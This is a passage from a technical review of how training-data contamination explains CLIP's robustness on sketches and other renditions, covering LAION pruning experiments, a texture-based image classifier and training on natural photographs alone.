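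*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* rejects this analysis as not rigorous because it assumes that the overlapping images have the same distribution as the test data. The paper's own comparison, which uses a small subset of the original training data, suggests that CLIP does well on natural shifts partly because the training data contain similar images. That evidence is thin, but the objection points to a real gap in the analysis. A search for copies misses a drawing of the same breed of dog in the same pose by another artist, which might help almost as much as a copy. The paper proposes cleaning the training data before testing robustness.

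### Deleting everything closer than ImageNet

Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this on a large scale. Their idea was to make LAION no more similar to a test set than ImageNet is, and then to see whether CLIP still outperforms ImageNet models. For each test image t, let

g(t) = max over y in ImageNet's training set of s(t, y),

where s is perceptual similarity. The set of all these values is ImageNet's similarity gap to the test set. A LAION image x is highly similar if s(t, x) > g(t) for at least one test image t, that is, if it is closer to some test image than anything in ImageNet's training set.

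The threshold differs between test images. Suppose the closest ImageNet image to a sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.60, and the closest one to a sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.45. A LAION drawing with a similarity of 0.50 to the violin sketch must be removed, but one with a similarity of 0.58 to the dog sketch can stay if it isn't too close to any other test image.

The experiment then has four steps:

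1. Compute g(t) for every image in the test set.
2. Delete every highly similar image from LAION-200M.
3. Add ImageNet's training images, each with the caption "a photo of a" and its category name.
4. Train a CLIP model from scratch on the result and test it.

Deletion alone could leave some test images further from the training data than from ImageNet. The third step prevents this by including ImageNet's images, so the nearest training image to t has a similarity of exactly g(t). The model is a ViT-B/32, a fairly small version of CLIP, and each training run takes several days on eight GPUs. The team repeated the procedure for each of the six test sets and once for all six together.

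Before the deletion, 97% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had a closer match in LAION-200M than in ImageNet, as did 87% of those in ImageNet-R but only 15% of ImageNet's own test photographs. Matching ImageNet's similarity to ImageNet-Sketch meant deleting 8.3 million images from LAION-200M, or roughly 170 for every sketch that had a closer match there. This removes far more than copies, but only about 4% of the training set, whereas the mildest near-pruning described earlier removed a quarter.

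### Accuracy after the deletion

| Images deleted from LAION-200M | Number deleted | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% |
| Highly similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% |
| Highly similar to ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% |
| Highly similar to any of the six test sets | 12,352,759 | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% |

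Removing the training images closest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on that test set by 5.4 points, and removing those closest to ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.4 points. Each removal also lowered accuracy on the other test set. Removing the images closest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R as much as removing those closest to ImageNet-R did, presumably because ImageNet-R includes many sketches and other drawings in similar styles.

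For each of the other four test sets, the procedure deleted between 139,000 and 377,000 images, and accuracy on that set changed by less than half a point. Changes this small mean little, because ObjectNet accuracy rose by 1.3 points after the procedure deleted images near ImageNet-V2, which is hard to explain except as chance variation between training runs. The drops on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are much larger than that.

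To test whether the added ImageNet photographs had kept the scores up, Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the experiment without them. Accuracy fell from 48.61% to 43.22% on sketches and from 72.63% to 68.28% on ImageNet-R, so the photographs made little difference to the pattern.

### The comparison with ImageNet models

Removing the highly similar images lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points, to 44.78%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared this with the roughly 14% that the robustness line predicts for an ImageNet model. CLIP still scored about 30 points higher, although its nearest training image to each sketch was no closer than the nearest image in ImageNet. Its advantage had been about 36 points before the removal, so the highly similar images were necessary for only about 15% of it.

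Shi and colleagues would object to this baseline, and their correction, which uses two standard tests, would probably shrink the 30 points. But the correction assumes that ImageNet and the web collections are closer to each other than to the shifted tests. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the finding that 97% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, their own example of a shifted test, have a closer match in LAION-200M than in ImageNet.

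The main result also holds without any line. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet scores 77.21% on ordinary photographs, much higher than these CLIP models, but only 27.58% on ImageNet-Sketch and 39.81% on ImageNet-R. After the deletions for those two test sets, CLIP still scores 44.78% on ImageNet-Sketch and 69.48% on ImageNet-R. The choice of baseline doesn't affect the 5.4-point loss either, because that figure compares two CLIP models with the same architecture and nearly the same training data.

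This refutes the hypothesis that CLIP does well on sketches mainly because it trained on images closer to the test sketches than anything in ImageNet. If that were right, CLIP should have fallen most of the way to the level of ImageNet models once those images were removed, and it did not come close. The only qualification is that CLIP's embeddings, which were used to measure similarity, have known weaknesses and probably missed some highly similar images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues believe the embeddings caught the vast majority but can't guarantee that they caught all of them.

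However, the 5.4 points don't fully measure what CLIP learned from the deleted images, because it could have learned the same things from other training images. If LAION has some drawings of violins very close to the test sketches and many others that are a little less close, CLIP may learn to recognize drawn violins from either group. Deleting the first group would then lower accuracy only slightly, even if that group alone would have been enough. The experiment shows that CLIP doesn't need the highly similar images as long as it is trained on the rest of LAION.

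### What was still in the training data

The rest of LAION includes many drawings. The rule deletes a drawing only if it is more similar to some test image than any ImageNet image is. For a test sketch of a dog, the most similar ImageNet image may be a photograph of a dog. A rough drawing of a wolf can easily be less similar to the sketch than that photograph is, in which case it would not be deleted for resembling that sketch. Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that sketches of other animals and objects stayed in the training set, and they leave open whether CLIP combines sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognize a sketched dog. In a follow-up study, they estimated that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the images after the deletion for all six test sets.

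The procedure also equalizes only the similarity of each test image's single nearest neighbor. If a test sketch's best match in ImageNet has a similarity of 0.60 and every other ImageNet image is below 0.50, the pruned LAION could contain a thousand images at 0.59 and still count as no more similar to that sketch than ImageNet is. To see how common such images are, Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted the training images whose similarity to their closest test image was more than 0.9 times that test image's threshold.

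| Test set | Pruned LAION-200M | ImageNet's training set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2,344,086 | 531,982 | 4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,919,398 | 326,517 | 6 |
| ImageNet-A | 1,118,150 | 138,975 | 8 |
| ObjectNet | 1,558,301 | 52,277 | 30 |
| ImageNet-R | 7,376,362 | 121,160 | 61 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,859,133 | 131,087 | 68 |

According to the study's text, the pruned sets have 5 to 20 times more images just outside the deleted zone than ImageNet does, but its own counts give much higher ratios for the two test sets most relevant here. Around ImageNet-Sketch, 8.9 million images lay just outside the deleted zone, more than the 8.3 million that had been inside it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this large and varied group to strongly influence CLIP's performance. If so, much of the remaining accuracy could still come from training images that resemble the test sketches only slightly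 less closely than the deleted ones did.

In a talk on the study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that the scale and diversity of the dataset lead CLIP to learn generalizable representations, although their experiment varied neither. Scale is also a doubtful explanation because Fang and colleagues had ruled out training set size as a cause of effective robustness. In the paper, Mayilvahanan and colleagues are more cautious in places, and they leave diversity and density for future work.

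CLIP's accuracy on an object is also related to how often that object appears in the training data, even after this kind of pruning. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared CLIP's accuracy on thousands of concepts, such as kinds of animal or object, with the number of training images that contain them. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in frequency. Similarity might have explained this, since a test image of a common object is more likely to have a close match in the training data. The study therefore trained CLIP on LAION-200M without the 50 million images most similar to its test sets. Accuracy fell sharply, but the relation between frequency and accuracy remained. Frequency helps explain why CLIP recognizes some objects better than others, but it doesn't explain why CLIP recognizes them in drawings, because the counts combine drawings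 with photographs.

The follow-up study presents its results as a direct challenge to the 2023 interpretation, on the ground that the earlier pruning dealt with sample contamination but not with domain contamination, the presence of other images from the test domain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had already acknowledged a similar limit in the 2023 paper, where they wrote that they did not claim to measure CLIP's true OOD performance. That would require removing every image of the test domain, whether or not it resembles a particular test image. They saw no fair way to do this, because a classifier would have to find all the sketches among 200 million images almost without error, and someone would first have to decide whether a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph counts as a sketch.

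## What counts as a domain, and how images are sorted into one

A year later, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found a way to do this by reversing the task. Their classifier only has to pick out images that are almost certainly photographs, rather than find every sketch, so they can discard any doubtful image. They still had to decide what separates a photograph from a rendition.

### Sample contamination and domain contamination

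Suppose a training set has no copy of a certain test sketch of a dog, nor anything close to it, but has a million sketches of cats, violins and fire trucks. The training set has no sample contamination for that test image, but it has domain contamination because the sketches belong to the test domain. A model trained on it has had many chances to learn how a few lines can represent fur or a wheel.

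Training on a copy of a test image helps a model mainly on that image, whereas training on a million other sketches can help it on every sketch, including new ones. A score on sketches therefore still measures how well the model recognizes them, even with domain contamination. Contamination undermines only the inference that the model learned to do so from photographs.

Whether a training set is contaminated also depends on how broadly one defines the domain. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) defines a domain as a group of images with a common style and treats DomainNet's sketches, quick drawings, paintings and clip art as separate domains. Mayilvahanan and colleagues combine all of these with ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R into a single rendition domain. If a model trains on photographs, paintings and clip art,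 sketches are a new domain under the narrow definition but not under the broad one. Narrow styles also lack sharp boundaries. For example, *What's in a Latent?* (2025) describes DomainNet's quick drawings as simple, rough sketches and its "sketch" images as more detailed, with shading and varied strokes. The broad definition makes the test harder because a model can't pass it by generalizing from paintings to sketches.

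### The texture rule

Mayilvahanan and colleagues separated natural images from renditions by texture. An image counts as natural if it preserves fine-grained texture, as photographs with minor filters and high-quality computer renderings do. It counts as a rendition if its textures are flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. A third class, "ambiguous", contains collages and other images with elements of both, images that are mainly text, and other edge cases.

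Texture is a sensible criterion because its absence seems to be what makes drawings hard for ImageNet models. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) noted in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, which introduced ImageNet-R, that classifiers rely heavily on natural texture, whereas people recognize scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs.

One of the researchers labeled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M by this rule, at 750 to 1,000 images per hour. A rough classifier first suggested labels, which the annotator checked in batches of 25. The suggestions may have swayed the annotator in doubtful cases. Two other researchers then relabeled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote matched the original label for 93% of them. The original label was probably one of the votes, in which case this figure somewhat overstates the agreement.

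The team's labeling handbook settles many of the hard cases:

| Image | Label |
|---|---|
| Photograph with a watermark or text on it | Natural |
| Traffic sign with a walking figure | Natural |
| Book or film cover with a naturalistic picture | Natural |
| Book or film cover with a stylized picture | Rendition |
| Stylized object against a wall or bedsheet | Rendition |
| Tattoo with the hand or back clearly visible | Ambiguous |
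| Sculpture with real objects around it | Ambiguous |
| Photograph of an object with a distinct drawn logo | Ambiguous |

The label depends on the texture of the depicted object, so a photograph of a drawing pinned to a wall is a rendition, although the camera recorded the texture of the paper and the wall. But a traffic sign counts as natural, even though the walking figure on it is as flat as any cartoon. Degraded photographs are harder still to classify. Under the handbook, a blurry or grainy image is natural if its texture survives, a rendition if it has lost significant texture, and ambiguous if it has little texture left, but the last two conditions are hard to tell apart.

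Sculptures and toys are the hardest to sort. A marble lion has plenty of fine texture, but the texture is of stone, not fur. Hendrycks and colleagues collected images for ImageNet-R with search terms that included "sculpture", "toy", "plush object" and "origami", so all of these are renditions by that test set's standard. The handbook has no explicit rule for a statue or a plush toy on its own. The classifier errors that Mayilvahanan and colleagues show include a sculpture and a large wooden ant that the annotator had labeled natural. A collection of "natural" images may therefore include many objects of the kind found in ImageNet-R, and the labeling rule suits ImageNet-Sketch much better.

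### Two strict classifiers

The team trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labeled images and kept 3,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing. They tried four methods, all starting from a large CLIP model trained on LAION-2B. One also uses the style network of Somepalli and colleagues. For each method, they measured precision, the share of images assigned to a class that really belong to it, and recall, the share of the class that the classifier finds. They set each classifier's confidence threshold so that precision on the validation images was 98%, then chose the classifier with the highest recall.

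For natural images, the winner was a CLIP image network fine-tuned to sort images into all three classes. For renditions, it was a classifier based on density ratios, a method that Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, had developed for another purpose. They wanted to divide test sets such as ImageNet-Sketch into images that could pass for ImageNet's and images that couldn't. To do so, they used a classifier's output to estimate the density ratio between the two collections:

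p_ref(x) / p_shift(x) = [p(ref | x) / p(shift | x)] × [p(shift) / p(ref)].

Here "ref" is ImageNet, "shift" is the test set, and the last factor corrects for their different sizes. If the ratio is below 0.2, the image is more than five times as typical of the test set as of ImageNet, and it counts as outside ImageNet's range. Pretraining on other data seemed to improve robustness mainly on these images. This method doesn't require a theory of texture. A photorealistic sketch can count as within ImageNet's range, and if the reference set were daytime photographs, a photograph taken at night could count as outside it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied the method to their own labels, with renditions as one group and everything else as the other.

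The strict thresholds have a high cost in recall. These are the results on the 3,000 LAION test images, which contain 1,000 of each class:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 95% | 44% |
| Renditions | 98% | 41% |

For every 1,000 natural images, the natural classifier correctly identifies about 440 and mislabels about 23 other images as natural. Its precision is 95% here because the team set the threshold on the validation images, and it didn't carry over perfectly. The results are almost the same with the majority-vote labels. Because these labels reflect human judgment, comparing the classifiers against them also answers the concern that CLIP's embeddings are a poor guide to style.

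### How many renditions each training set contains

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then ran both classifiers on ImageNet's training set, the full LAION-200M, and the version of LAION-200M they had pruned for all six test sets in their earlier experiment. They counted an image as ambiguous if the two classifiers disagreed.

| Training set | Natural, strict | Rendition, strict | Natural, default | Rendition, default |
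|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 28.4% | 7.9% | 60.7% | 13.9% |
| LAION-200M after pruning | 29.6% | 6.4% | 63.0% | 11.8% |
| ImageNet | 36.0% | 0.4% | 89.2% | 1.2% |

The strict figures are lower bounds. They imply 16 million renditions in LAION-200M, but the true number is probably much higher. The rendition classifier found only 35–41% of the renditions in the validation and test images. If it finds the same fraction in LAION-200M, the 7.9% of images it labeled as renditions implies a true share of around 20%. The hand labels suggest a slightly higher share. Of the 19,000 labeled images, 4,978 (26%) are renditions, and the share is 23% in the training portion alone, which the team did not balance by class. At those rates, LAION-200M would contain 46 to 52 million renditions.

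ImageNet's creators told annotators to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, though a few categories, such as triceratops, were bound to contain renditions. *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022) provides an independent check. Ecologists examined 13,450 ImageNet validation images of living wild species and found that 1.4% showed illustrations, sculptures, stuffed toys or other artificial animals. In the hand-labeled sample from ImageNet's standard test set, 1.6% of the images are renditions. Both figures are well above the strict estimate of 0.4% but far below LAION's.

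Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that the earlier pruning had removed 3.75 million of LAION-200M's clear renditions and left 12.0 million, or about three-quarters.

### Mixed test sets and their cleaned versions

The team also labeled 1,000 images from each of the ImageNet and DomainNet test sets. Several of these test sets contain images from outside their intended domain, so the team built cleaned versions, keeping only images that the strict classifiers assign to that domain.

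| Test set | Natural, per 1,000 | Rendition, per 1,000 | Ambiguous, per 1,000 | Full size | Cleaned size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 934 | 16 | 50 | 50,000 | 17,864 |
| ObjectNet | 917 | 2 | 81 | 18,574 | 9,347 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49 | 937 | 14 | 50,889 | 34,564 |
| ImageNet-R | 22 | 859 | 119 | 30,000 | 15,847 |
| DomainNet photographs | 836 | 111 | 53 | 175,327 | 60,148 |
| DomainNet paintings | 101 | 795 | 104 | 75,759 | 36,020 |
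| DomainNet infographics | 134 | 720 | 146 | 53,201 | 14,957 |

Natural images are easy for a model trained on photographs, so including them in a test of paintings can hide some of the model's weakness on paintings. The problem is serious for DomainNet's paintings and infographics but smaller for the two ImageNet sets of renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list ImageNet-R among the test sets in which at least 5% of the images come from the opposite domain. That is consistent with the 9.8% share of natural images found using the classifiers' default settings, but the share is 2.2% according to the researchers' own hand labels.

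Cleaning also removes nearly two-thirds of ImageNet's test images, although 93% of them are natural according to hand labels, and leaves 15 of the 1,000 categories with no images. The remaining images are the clearest examples of their style, which may make them easier or harder to recognize. Comparing two models on the same cleaned set is therefore safer than comparing one model's scores before and after cleaning.

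### Renditions that slip through

Applying the strict classifiers to LAION-200M produced two training sets, LAION-Natural with 56.7 million images and LAION-Rendition with 15.7 million. The experiments in the next section depend on LAION-Natural containing very few renditions.

At 98% precision, 2% of LAION-Natural, or 1.1 million images, would not be natural. At the 95% precision measured on the test images, 2.8 million would not be. Both figures are probably too high, because only a third of the validation and test images are natural, compared with about half of all 19,000 labeled images. If half the images were natural, the classifier would wrongly accept roughly half as many images for each one it correctly accepted. LAION-Natural would then contain something like 0.6 to 1.5 million images that aren't natural, and some of these would be ambiguous rather than clear renditions.

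This proportion is no worse than in ImageNet, where 6.6% of the hand-labeled test images aren't natural. The team trained ResNet-50 networks on about a million ImageNet images that had passed a looser version of the natural filter, and they performed about as well on renditions as networks trained on unfiltered images. But LAION-Natural may contain many times more renditions than ImageNet, and a model could learn something from several hundred thousand drawings.

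Renditions the filter misses can only help CLIP recognize sketches, so if CLIP does badly on sketches after training on LAION-Natural, they can't be the reason. With a perfect filter, CLIP would presumably do a little worse.

### Photographs that the filter discards

Over-filtering is a more serious concern because it could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to missing renditions. The strict classifiers exclude 127 million images, or 64% of LAION-200M, from both training sets. Judging by the hand labels and the default settings, some 40 to 65 million of these are natural images that the filter couldn't classify confidently.

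Comparing LAION-Natural with an equally large random sample of LAION-200M controls for dataset size, but not for which photographs the filter removed. The filter may favor plain, typical photographs over unusual ones, and variety among photographs might help a model recognize drawings. It may also favor some objects over others. If it discarded more photographs of violins than of dogs, CLIP could do worse on drawn violins because it had trained on too few images of violins of any kind. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for the mix of objects. CLIP learns to recognize photographs about as well from LAION-Natural as from a random sample, so the filter didn't do severe general damage, but it may still have removed photographs that help specifically with recognizing drawings.

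The filter also discards the truly ambiguous images, about 50 million judging by the hand labels. Some of them show a drawing and a real object together, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect these to be especially useful for training. Removing them is consistent with the aim, since a photograph with a large cartoon in it exposes the model to renditions. But a comparison between LAION-Natural and ordinary LAION data then reflects the effect of losing mixed images as well as clear renditions.

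### Sorting by viewpoint, corruption or place

Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the method to work on any shift where someone can label a small set of examples. Kempf and colleagues suggest extending it to separate styles, so that one could remove only the sketches or only the paintings from LAION, but they lacked the computing power to try it.

Some viewpoints and conditions are easy to describe. *VUDG* (2025), a video dataset, defines domains such as first-person footage, surveillance cameras, fog and night in a phrase each. ObjectNet's odd angles are harder to describe, because what counts as odd depends on the object, and a chair can be turned by any number of degrees. CLIP's embeddings are also known to represent orientation and viewpoint poorly, so a sorter built on them would probably make many errors.

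Corruptions such as blur are also a matter of degree. Under the texture rule, a photograph blurred badly enough to lose its texture counts as a rendition or as ambiguous, so LAION-Natural presumably excludes many blurry photographs as well as drawings. This makes it a poor starting point for testing how well CLIP handles blur it hasn't trained on. For shifts like these, a graded measure may be more practical than a boundary. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) scores 33 test sets by their distance from ImageNet and finds that CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet does worse on the more distant sets.

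Some domains can't be labeled by eye. Hendrycks and colleagues sorted Google StreetView pictures of shops by country, year and camera, using the records that came with the images. Shops in France looked noticeably different from those in North America, and error rates there roughly doubled. But the researchers found no conspicuous and consistent sign of the year or the camera in the images. Web images seldom come with such reliable records.

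The caption is the best available clue to an image's location. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) counts captions that contain a country's name or adjective, which misses captions that name only a city. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) infers the country using a language model and a database of place names. This method reached 91% precision and 93% recall on 5,000 hand-checked captions. But many captions give no location. Among captions from LAION's English-language data that mention any of 20 common things, such as houses and roads, 55% gave none, and for kitchens the share was 83%. Removing every image whose caption points to Kenya would therefore probably leave most pictures of Kenyan kitchens in the training set. Sorting by the picture instead would require labeled examples to check against, and Basu and colleagues found no reliable way to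 validate that on web data.

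## Training on natural photographs alone

Training CLIP on LAION-Natural directly tests whether the variety of photographs on the web enables it to recognize drawings. If so, CLIP should still do well on sketches after training on web photographs alone. If CLIP relies on the millions of renditions in its usual training data, its accuracy on sketches should fall toward that of ImageNet models.

### Pairs of equal-sized training sets

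Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained one CLIP model from scratch on all 57 million images in LAION-Natural and others on random subsets of 45, 30 and 16 million. They paired each model with a second one trained on an equally large random sample of LAION-200M, which contains photographs, renditions and mixed images in their usual proportions. Every model was a ViT-B/32, the same small version of CLIP as in the 2023 study, and went through its training set 32 times in batches of 16,384 images. The two models in each pair therefore differed only in the kinds of image they were trained on.

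To compare the two, the team divides one accuracy by the other and calls the result the relative corrected OOD accuracy. For a test set T and training sets of n images,

R(T) = acc_T(LAION-Natural, n) / acc_T(random sample of LAION-200M, n).

"Corrected" means that the test domain was removed from the training data. A ratio of 1 means that CLIP trained on photographs alone is as accurate on the test as CLIP trained on an ordinary mixture of web images, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it is half as accurate. The accuracies themselves also matter, because 4% against 10% gives the same ratio as 36% against 90%.

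### Accuracy on photographs and renditions

These results are for the largest pair, with 57 million images each. The natural figures are averages over ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and DomainNet's photographs. The rendition figures are averages over ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and DomainNet's five other styles.

| Test sets | LAION-Natural | Random sample | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
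| Natural, cleaned | 39.72% | 36.99% | 1.07 |
| Renditions, cleaned | 17.81% | 39.58% | 0.45 |
| Natural, standard | 36.88% | 37.62% | 0.98 |
| Renditions, standard | 21.98% | 40.66% | 0.54 |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions but none on photographs. On most of the cleaned rendition sets it kept about 40% of its accuracy, and this share stayed much the same from 16 million to 57 million training images. Chance can easily produce a difference of a point or so between two CLIP models, but not a 22-point gap that recurs at every training-set size.

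Cleaning the test sets widened the gap from 19 points to 22. According to the hand labels, on average about 5% of the images in the seven standard rendition sets are natural and another 6% are ambiguous. Removing these easier images lowered the LAION-Natural model's score by 4.2 points and the random-sample model's by only 1.1.

The cleaned sets are also biased, though, because the same two classifiers selected both the training images and the cleaned test images. The cleaned photographs are therefore the kind that LAION-Natural contains, which probably explains why the LAION-Natural model is ahead by 2.7 points on them but slightly behind on the standard photographs. The standard sets don't have this bias, and the ratio on them is still only 0.54. A fair estimate is therefore that about half of the accuracy on renditions remains, or a little less.

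At their default settings, the classifiers label about 61% of LAION-200M as natural, so a random sample of 57 million images contains about 35 million natural ones. LAION-Natural contains over 60% more natural images, yet CLIP trained on it was no more accurate on ordinary photographs than CLIP trained on the random sample. Either the other images in the random sample also help CLIP recognize photographs, or the filter kept photographs that are less varied and so less useful. In the second case, the reduced variety could also lower accuracy on renditions.

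### Putting renditions back

The LAION-Natural model could have done badly on renditions because its training data lacked the unusual photographs and mixed images that the filter discarded, rather than because it lacked clear renditions. To test this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues made LAION-Mix-13M by replacing 13 million images in LAION-Natural with images from LAION-Rendition, keeping the total at 57 million. They also made a second version with 16 million renditions. Neither version contains any of the discarded images.

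| Training set, 57 million images | Natural, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| LAION-Mix-13M | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| LAION-Mix-16M | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99% | 39.58% |

LAION-Mix, which replaces 13 million of the photographs in LAION-Natural with renditions, brought accuracy on renditions back to the level of the random sample and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. Like LAION-Natural, LAION-Mix lacks the discarded images, so they weren't needed to restore accuracy on renditions.

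It is less clear how much the ambiguous images contribute, and the answer depends on how many renditions the random sample contains. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that renditions make up 7.9% to 13.86% of the sample, or 4.5 to 7.9 million images. If so, the random-sample model nearly matched the accuracy of the LAION-Mix-13M model with far fewer clear renditions, and they suggest that its larger share of ambiguous images helped. But based on the hand labels, the share may be about 23%, or 13 million of the sample's 57 million images. LAION-Mix-13M would then have about as many renditions as the random sample and about the same accuracy, so there would be little reason to think the ambiguous images helped.

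The experiment shows that adding renditions is enough to restore accuracy, but it doesn't test the effect of the photographs that the filter removed. Including them might also have raised the 17.81% somewhat. Testing this would require recovering those photographs, perhaps by hand-checking a sample, and adding them to the training set.

### Effective robustness on each kind of shift

The same pattern appears in effective robustness, which is accuracy on a shifted test set beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues set the baseline by training ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet subsets of various sizes. They made two plots of these networks and the CLIP models. The vertical axis shows average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet in the first plot, and on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R in the second.

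On the photographic test sets, all the CLIP models had similar effective robustness, whether they were trained on LAION-200M, LAION-Natural, LAION-Rendition or a mixture. On the rendition test sets, their effective robustness varied widely. LAION-Natural models had the lowest of the CLIP models and were much closer to the ImageNet networks than LAION-Rendition models were. LAION-Mix-13M models came closest to those trained on ordinary LAION data. The CLIP models differed in a similar way on DomainNet's styles. The ImageNet networks' DomainNet scores are not comparable, because the team tested those networks only on the categories DomainNet shares with ImageNet.

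This comparison largely avoids Shi and colleagues' objection that a model can look robust only because ImageNet is a poor match for its training data. The LAION-Natural and LAION-200M models were trained on images from the same web collection and have about the same accuracy on photographs, so a mismatch with ImageNet can hardly explain why they perform differently on sketches.

The result for photographs limits Mayilvahanan and colleagues' conclusion that domain contamination drives CLIP's robustness. Their evidence is strong for renditions, but CLIP's robustness on ObjectNet and the other photographic sets did not depend on renditions, so it must come from something else in the web data. LAION-Natural may contain many photographs of objects at odd angles and in odd places, which would be another kind of contamination. The experiment doesn't address this because the team sorted the images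 by texture, not by viewpoint.

### How many renditions a model needs

Since about 13 million renditions suffice, the team then varied the mixture of renditions and natural images. In one series of runs, they kept the total number of images fixed and changed the proportions. They plotted each model's average accuracy on photographs against its average accuracy on renditions and took the point furthest from the origin as the best. In the best mixtures, renditions made up between a quarter and a half of the training set.

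The table above is consistent with that direction. LAION-Natural, with practically no renditions, has a distance from the origin of 43.5. LAION-Mix-13M has about one rendition for every 3.4 natural images and a distance of 56.4, and LAION-Mix-16M has one for every 2.6 and a distance of 57.1.

The range was about the same for each total size, but the evidence is limited because LAION-Rendition has only 16 million images. An even mixture can therefore have at most 32 million images, and a mixture of 57 million can be at most 28% renditions. The optimum also applies only when both kinds of image matter equally, and a user who mainly wants to classify photographs would need fewer renditions. Ordinary web data may already be close to the optimum, since the unbalanced part of the hand-labeled sample has 2,978 renditions and 7,268 natural images, a ratio of about 1 to 2.4.

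These results differ from those of Nguyen and colleagues, who found that mixing two web sources gave less robustness than using the better source alone. Each of their sources already contained several kinds of image. They also averaged the outputs of one model trained on YFCC and another trained on LAION, and the averaged predictions fell on the same robustness line as a single model trained on an equal mixture of the two. Separately trained models can't learn from each other's data, so a mixture's intermediate robustness does not show that training on one source helped with the other.

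Mayilvahanan and colleagues also started from several fixed sets of natural images of different sizes and added more and more renditions to each. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Models must therefore learn something from photographs that helps with drawings, even if photographs alone aren't enough. Plausibly, a model learns from photographs which parts a violin has and what it is called, and then needs only some drawings to recognize those parts in line and flat color.

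The models with more photographs trained on more images in total and, if the team again used 32 passes over the data, for more steps. Some of their advantage could therefore come from better image and text networks in general rather than from features that photographs and drawings share. Adding a few renditions still raised accuracy on renditions more than adding a far larger number of photographs. It also slightly raised accuracy on photographs, but that gain soon leveled off as more renditions were added.

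In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a text-to-image model on 9.11 million photographs, after removing images whose captions or CLIP embeddings suggested art. When they inspected 10,000 of the remaining images by hand, they found about 70 with some artwork, mostly sculptures, logos and installations. They also replaced the CLIP text encoder that such models often use with one trained only on text, because CLIP might have brought in visual knowledge of art.

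They then adapted the model to each of 17 artists by training a small set of additional weights on 9 to 50 of the artist's paintings. People compared the adapted model's pictures with those of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on plenty of art, and judged which were closer in style to reference paintings. They chose the adapted model in 76.2% of comparisons when Stable Diffusion received only the artist's name, but in only 31.5% against StyleAligned, the best method built on Stable Diffusion, which transfers a style into new pictures. On a measure of style similarity, StyleAligned scored 0.47 with Stable Diffusion and 0.22 with the photograph-trained model, which seems to show that training on photographs alone had left that model poorly prepared for paintings.

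Generating one painter's style is a different task from recognizing hundreds of objects in any style, so this doesn't confirm the result for CLIP. But in both cases, a model trained on many photographs did poorly on art at first, then improved after training on comparatively little of it. Ren and colleagues needed only a few dozen paintings because each adapter had to learn just one style.

### Whether web-scale data create an "illusion" of generalization

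In their abstract, Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". On their project page, they make the milder claim that having renditions in the training set significantly influences CLIP's performance on them. In the body of the paper, they conclude that CLIP generalizes slightly, but much less than researchers had assumed.

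The strong version of this explanation has considerable support. LAION-Natural has about 44 times as many images as ImageNet's training set, drawn from all over the web and paired with free-form captions instead of category labels. If models could learn to recognize drawings from a wide variety of photographs, this dataset gave them a good chance to do so. Yet Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that performance still dropped to levels similar to those of ImageNet-trained models. CLIP's scores on ImageNet-Sketch are therefore not a measure of how well it applies knowledge from photographs to sketches.

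They connect the failure to shortcut learning, in which a model solves a task with features that people don't mainly rely on, such as texture instead of shape. A model can identify a dog in a photograph largely by its texture, so training on more photographs may do little to make it use outlines. They think adding natural images alone is unlikely to solve this.

Even so, 17.81% is well above chance, which is at most 0.5% because the rendition tests have between 200 and 1,000 categories. The LAION-Natural model also kept nearly half the accuracy of a model whose training data included renditions. If "illusion" were literally true, this accuracy would have disappeared too.

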